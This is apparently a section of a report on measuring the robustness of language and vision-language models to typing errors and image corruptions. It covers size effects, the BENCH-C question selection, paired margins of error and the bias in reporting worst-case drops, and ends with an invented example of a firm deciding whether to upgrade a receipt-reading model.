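Typing errors still considerably reduce newer models' scores. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Qwen3.5-9B lost 14 points to keyboard errors and 28 to another kind of character error, which the paper calls typoswap, both at a severity of 0.1. Its score on clean text was 84.5%, lower than the 93.2% Zhuo and colleagues reported for the older Qwen3-8B, which suggests the two tests were set up differently. The larger losses are therefore not evidence that Qwen3.5 is less robust than Qwen3.

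### Whether size helps more than with images

Size seems to help more consistently with text than with images, at least when measured by the share of its clean score that a model keeps. In the multilingual study, the largest model kept a greater share than the smallest in two families and tied in the third. The largest model also kept a greater share among the Gemma 2 models with one error, among the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with single-character tokens, and among the mT5 models on natural language inference. On images, Saxena and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3-VL model lost 5% of its clean score on MMMU-Pro while the smallest lost nothing.

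The drop in points less often shows that larger models are more robust. It clearly shrank with size where every model scored high on clean text, as in the test with dictionary definitions, but it stayed level or grew where the small models scored close to guessing. The larger model also had the larger drop on one benchmark in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026). The worst of five error types lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 8.6 points and Sarashina-0.5B's by only 4.0, but the larger model kept 90% of its clean score and the smaller one 87%. The scores are consistent with a test of only 128 questions, so the difference in retention could easily be chance.

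The findings on retention also have exceptions. In *LANTERN* (2026), larger models had a slight advantage when the researchers duplicated letters in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 held up best, staying close to its original score even at a 50% error rate. A small model can do this if it scores little better than chance on clean questions, because it then has little accuracy to lose.

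Text and image results differ partly because the studies tested different ranges of model size. Saxena and colleagues' smallest vision-language models had 4 billion parameters, while several of the text studies included models with 1 billion or fewer, and much of the benefit of size comes from including those very small models. When every character was its own token, retention rose from 41% to 95% between Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, but only from 95% to 97% between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. Among larger models, size made a big difference mainly when the text was heavily damaged, for example by invisible characters, which affected Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B very differently.

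## What a fair comparison of two models requires

If one vision-language model scores higher than another on clean images, it will usually also answer more questions correctly on mildly degraded ones. But clean-image scores are a poor guide to how much accuracy each model will lose, and small differences between published scores may be due to chance. A buyer who needs more certainty has to test both models on the same degraded images.

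### Clean scores as a substitute

The correlations below come from the accuracies that Saxena et al. and Sui et al. report for each model. A positive figure in the last column means models with higher clean accuracy tended to lose more points.

| Test | Models | Clean accuracy and degraded accuracy | Clean accuracy and drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 9 | 0.97 | −0.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | 9 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
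| BENCH-C | 13 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

Clean accuracy correlates highly with degraded accuracy partly because the average drops were small compared with the differences between models. Harsher damage can change the models' ranking, as sixfold enlargement did for the three Qwen3-VL models. Clean scores also poorly predicted robustness on OCR-Robust's charts. Effective robustness would adjust for clean accuracy, but calculating it requires results from many models to fit the line relating clean to degraded accuracy.

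Erol cites a 2024 benchmark, MMRobustBench, which reportedly applied 14 corruptions to seven test sets and found only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy. This is hard to check because Erol's reference list gives no preprint number for the paper and no copy appears to be publicly available. Erol's one-sentence summary also doesn't define robustness. If robustness meant the drop in accuracy, a weak correlation would be unsurprising, but if it meant accuracy on degraded images, the finding would contradict the table.

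### Questions that barely react to damage

Many test questions are little use for measuring robustness because models give the same answer however poor the image is. Sui and colleagues built BENCH-C to exclude such questions. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and ran three small models on them, applying 19 corruptions at five severities. For 2,250 questions, at least one model never changed its answer as any of the corruptions got stronger. The researchers removed those and chose 849 of the rest for their combination of unstable answers and varied content.

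A model's average drop in score is smaller when the test includes questions that degraded input doesn't affect. Qwen2.5-VL lost an average of 11.5 points on the 849 selected questions. If it had lost nothing on the other 3,151, its average drop on the full set would have been 2.4 points.

Points earned by guessing have a similar effect. *ChEF* (2023) puts the score for random guessing at 27.6% on MMBench and 35.8% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. It found that corruption lowered total accuracy only slightly but removed a significant part of the accuracy above guessing.

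BENCH-C's selection makes differences easier to see, but it also exaggerates how often damage causes errors, and Sui and colleagues warn against using the results as failure rates. The selection also depends on the three small models used to make it. Leaving out any one of them and repeating the selection kept between 641 and 727 of the original 849 questions. A tester could report results for both the full set and a responsive subset, as long as neither model being compared was used to choose the subset.

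BENCH-C also shows what happens to individual answers. Across all 13 models and all corruptions:

| Clean image | Degraded image | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Accuracy fell by about 7 points, while nearly 17% of answers switched between right and wrong. When an answer stayed right, the probability the model gave it fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Accuracy doesn't capture this small drop, but most of the harm to answers that had been right showed up as wrong answers. Measuring the drop requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

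### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of all the questions that someone could have asked, so a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this variation, for a score based on right and wrong answers:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy on the 869 questions from MMBench, this is 1.02 points. If two models each have this standard error and their errors are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 1.44 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.8 points. An interval built this way would contain the true difference in about 95 of 100 repetitions with new questions.

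By this calculation, Qwen3-VL-30B's lead of 2.3 points over Qwen3-VL-4B on clean MMBench images could be chance.

A claim about robustness is harder to establish than a claim about accuracy because it depends on four scores, one for each model on clean images and one for each on degraded images. In the 200-question test by Ngnawé and colleagues, altered contrast widened Qwen3-VL-32B's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-32B by 5 points, but the margin of error on that increase is about 9 points if the four scores vary independently. They probably don't, because all four come from the same questions, and a calculation that accounts for this could give a much narrower margin.

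### Pairing the answers

When two models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the difference in their scores. If b is the share that only the new model gets right and c the share that only the old one gets right, then:

Lead = b − c

Standard error of the lead = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

This is Miller's paired formula, applied to answers that are either right or wrong. The margin depends mainly on how often exactly one of the models is right. For two models that both score 90% on 869 questions:

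| Questions that only one model gets right | 95% margin on the lead |
|---|---|
| 18% (errors unrelated) | 2.8 points |
| 10% | 2.1 points |
| 6% | 1.6 points |
| 2% | 0.9 points |

Models usually get many of the same questions wrong, so pairing their results by question narrows the margin of error on the difference between their scores without requiring more questions. Pairing needs each model's answer to every question, and most papers publish only the totals.

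Even with pairing, a very small test can miss real differences. Erol compared the two main models in the blur experiment using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where exactly one model is right. Only six of the 100 images qualified, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.68). The paired margin of error is nearly 5 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points.

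Some variation comes from the model rather than the questions, because many services pick each word partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A tester can check for this by running the old model twice and treating the second run as the new model, which should show no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind.

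Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions also contributes to the variance. Miller advises against lowering the randomness setting to get steadier scores, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

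In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), for example, the paired difference with one answer per question was 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging the answers from five successive training snapshots raised the ratio to 3.5.

Repeated answers to one question, or several degraded copies of one photo, don't count as extra questions. BENCH-C contains 80,655 degraded images but only 849 questions, so a tester who treats every image as independent will get a margin of error that is far too narrow. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. The tester can fix this by averaging the results for each question first, or by using a formula that treats all copies of a question as one group.

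### The worst of many settings

The measured worst-case drop tends to be too large because the tester picks it after seeing the results. Suppose a model's true drop is 2 points in each of 133 settings, and each measured drop has a standard error of 0.8 points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 133 measurements will on average be 2.6 standard errors too high, so the tester would report a worst-case drop of about 4 points. In practice the settings share questions, so their errors are partly correlated and the exaggeration is smaller.

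Chance can't explain the largest drops on MMBench, which were between 26 and 34 points for every model. It matters more on MMMU-Pro, where both Molmo2 models had a worst-case drop of 5.6 points. If altering an image changed whether the answer was right on 15% of the 532 questions, 133 harmless settings with independent errors would produce a worst-case drop of about 4 points by chance.

The tester can avoid this problem by using half of the questions to find the worst setting and the other half to measure the drop in that setting.

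Searching for settings where one model beats the other carries the same risk. With 133 separate tests at the usual 5% level, about seven would show a significant difference even if the two models were equally good. The tester can choose a few settings in advance or use a stricter threshold. The *evalci* software includes corrections for multiple tests.

### Image size, answer format and model versions

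Commercial services shrink images by different amounts, and shrinking reduces noise. To give both models the same pixels, a tester has to resize the photo to fit within both services' limits before adding noise. An image of 768 × 1,024 pixels, for example, is within the limits of both GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra. The file format should be lossless, such as PNG, because JPEG compression alters noise.

That test compares the models, but a buyer's results also depend on how each service processes images. A second test should therefore send the original photos to each service with the settings the buyer would use.

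The program that marks the answers can favour one model. If it recognises only "B", it will mark a new model's correct answers wrong when they are written as "Answer: (B)". Losing 3% of answers this way would be larger than most of the differences between generations on clean MMBench-style questions. Lenient marking can hide differences between models. Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared one content word with a human caption. The half-billion-parameter model scored 92.2% and the 7-billion one 91.0%, but Erol warns that this doesn't show equal quality.

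A fair comparison counts declined answers separately from wrong ones. In one of Erol's examples, the question was whether the boats in a photo were seaworthy. The larger model replied that the image alone wasn't enough to tell, and this was marked wrong because the answer key had "yes". In VB, GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o mainly because it declined to answer more often.

Comparisons over time also need exact version names. A service may offer a model under both a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and a general name, which the developer can later switch to an updated version. Two tests that record only the general name could involve different models.

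Developers eventually withdraw old models, after which nobody can run them on new questions. A tester who wants to compare future models with today's should save the exact image files, the instructions and every answer. It also helps to rerun the same stored copy of an open-weight model in each round of testing. If its score changes by more than its usual variation between runs, something in the test has changed.

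### A procedure for comparing two models

1. Choose two dated versions from one model family that differ in only one respect where possible, such as generation or tier. Decide on the main measure and the corruptions before running anything. Ishmam et al. (2025), in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, offer a combined score that users can tailor to their needs, but choosing its weights after seeing the results could favour either model.
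2. Resize the images to a size that both services leave unchanged, add the damage, and send identical files with identical instructions.
3. Test clean images, no images, and at least three severities of each relevant corruption.
4. Count right, wrong, declined and unreadable answers separately. Check the unreadable ones by hand.
5. Calculate the paired lead and its margin at each severity, treating all versions of one image as a single question.
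6. Repeat the test with real photos and the services' ordinary settings.

### An invented upgrade decision

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses a model to read the totals on photographed receipts, and the developer releases a successor that costs 2 cents more per receipt. The firm prepares 1,000 clear photos at 768 × 1,024 pixels and makes three faded, noisy copies of each. Without images, neither model gets any totals right. The other results are:

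| Images | Old: right / wrong / declined | New: right / wrong / declined | Only old right | Only new right | New model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 940 / 50 / 10 | 960 / 20 / 20 | 15 | 35 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| Mild | 920 / 65 / 15 | 945 / 25 / 30 | 20 | 45 | 2.5 ± 1.6 |
| Medium | 870 / 105 / 25 | 890 / 40 / 70 | 45 | 65 | 2.0 ± 2.1 |
| Strong | 780 / 180 / 40 | 770 / 60 / 170 | 80 | 70 | −1.0 ± 2.4 |

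The new model reads more totals correctly from clean and mildly damaged photos. At the strongest level of damage, the test doesn't show which model gets more right. From clean photos to the strongest damage, the new model drops 19 points and the old one drops 16, so a ranking by drop would put the old model first.

The wrong answers matter more to the firm. Suppose a wrong total costs $5 to correct later, and a declined receipt costs 50 cents because a clerk types in the total. For 1,000 badly damaged photos, the old model's errors and refusals cost $920. The new model's cost $385, or $405 including its higher processing price. At these prices for refusals and processing, the new model is cheaper on such photos as long as a wrong total costs more than about 71 cents.

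The firm then sends 200 real, poor-quality photos to both services at full size. The new model reads 164 correctly and the old one 148. Only the new model is right on 28 photos and only the old one on 12, so the new model leads by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. The new service may be keeping more of the original resolution, though the real photos also differ from the artificial ones in other ways. Either way, the firm has good reason to upgrade, provided it sends the declined receipts to a clerk.
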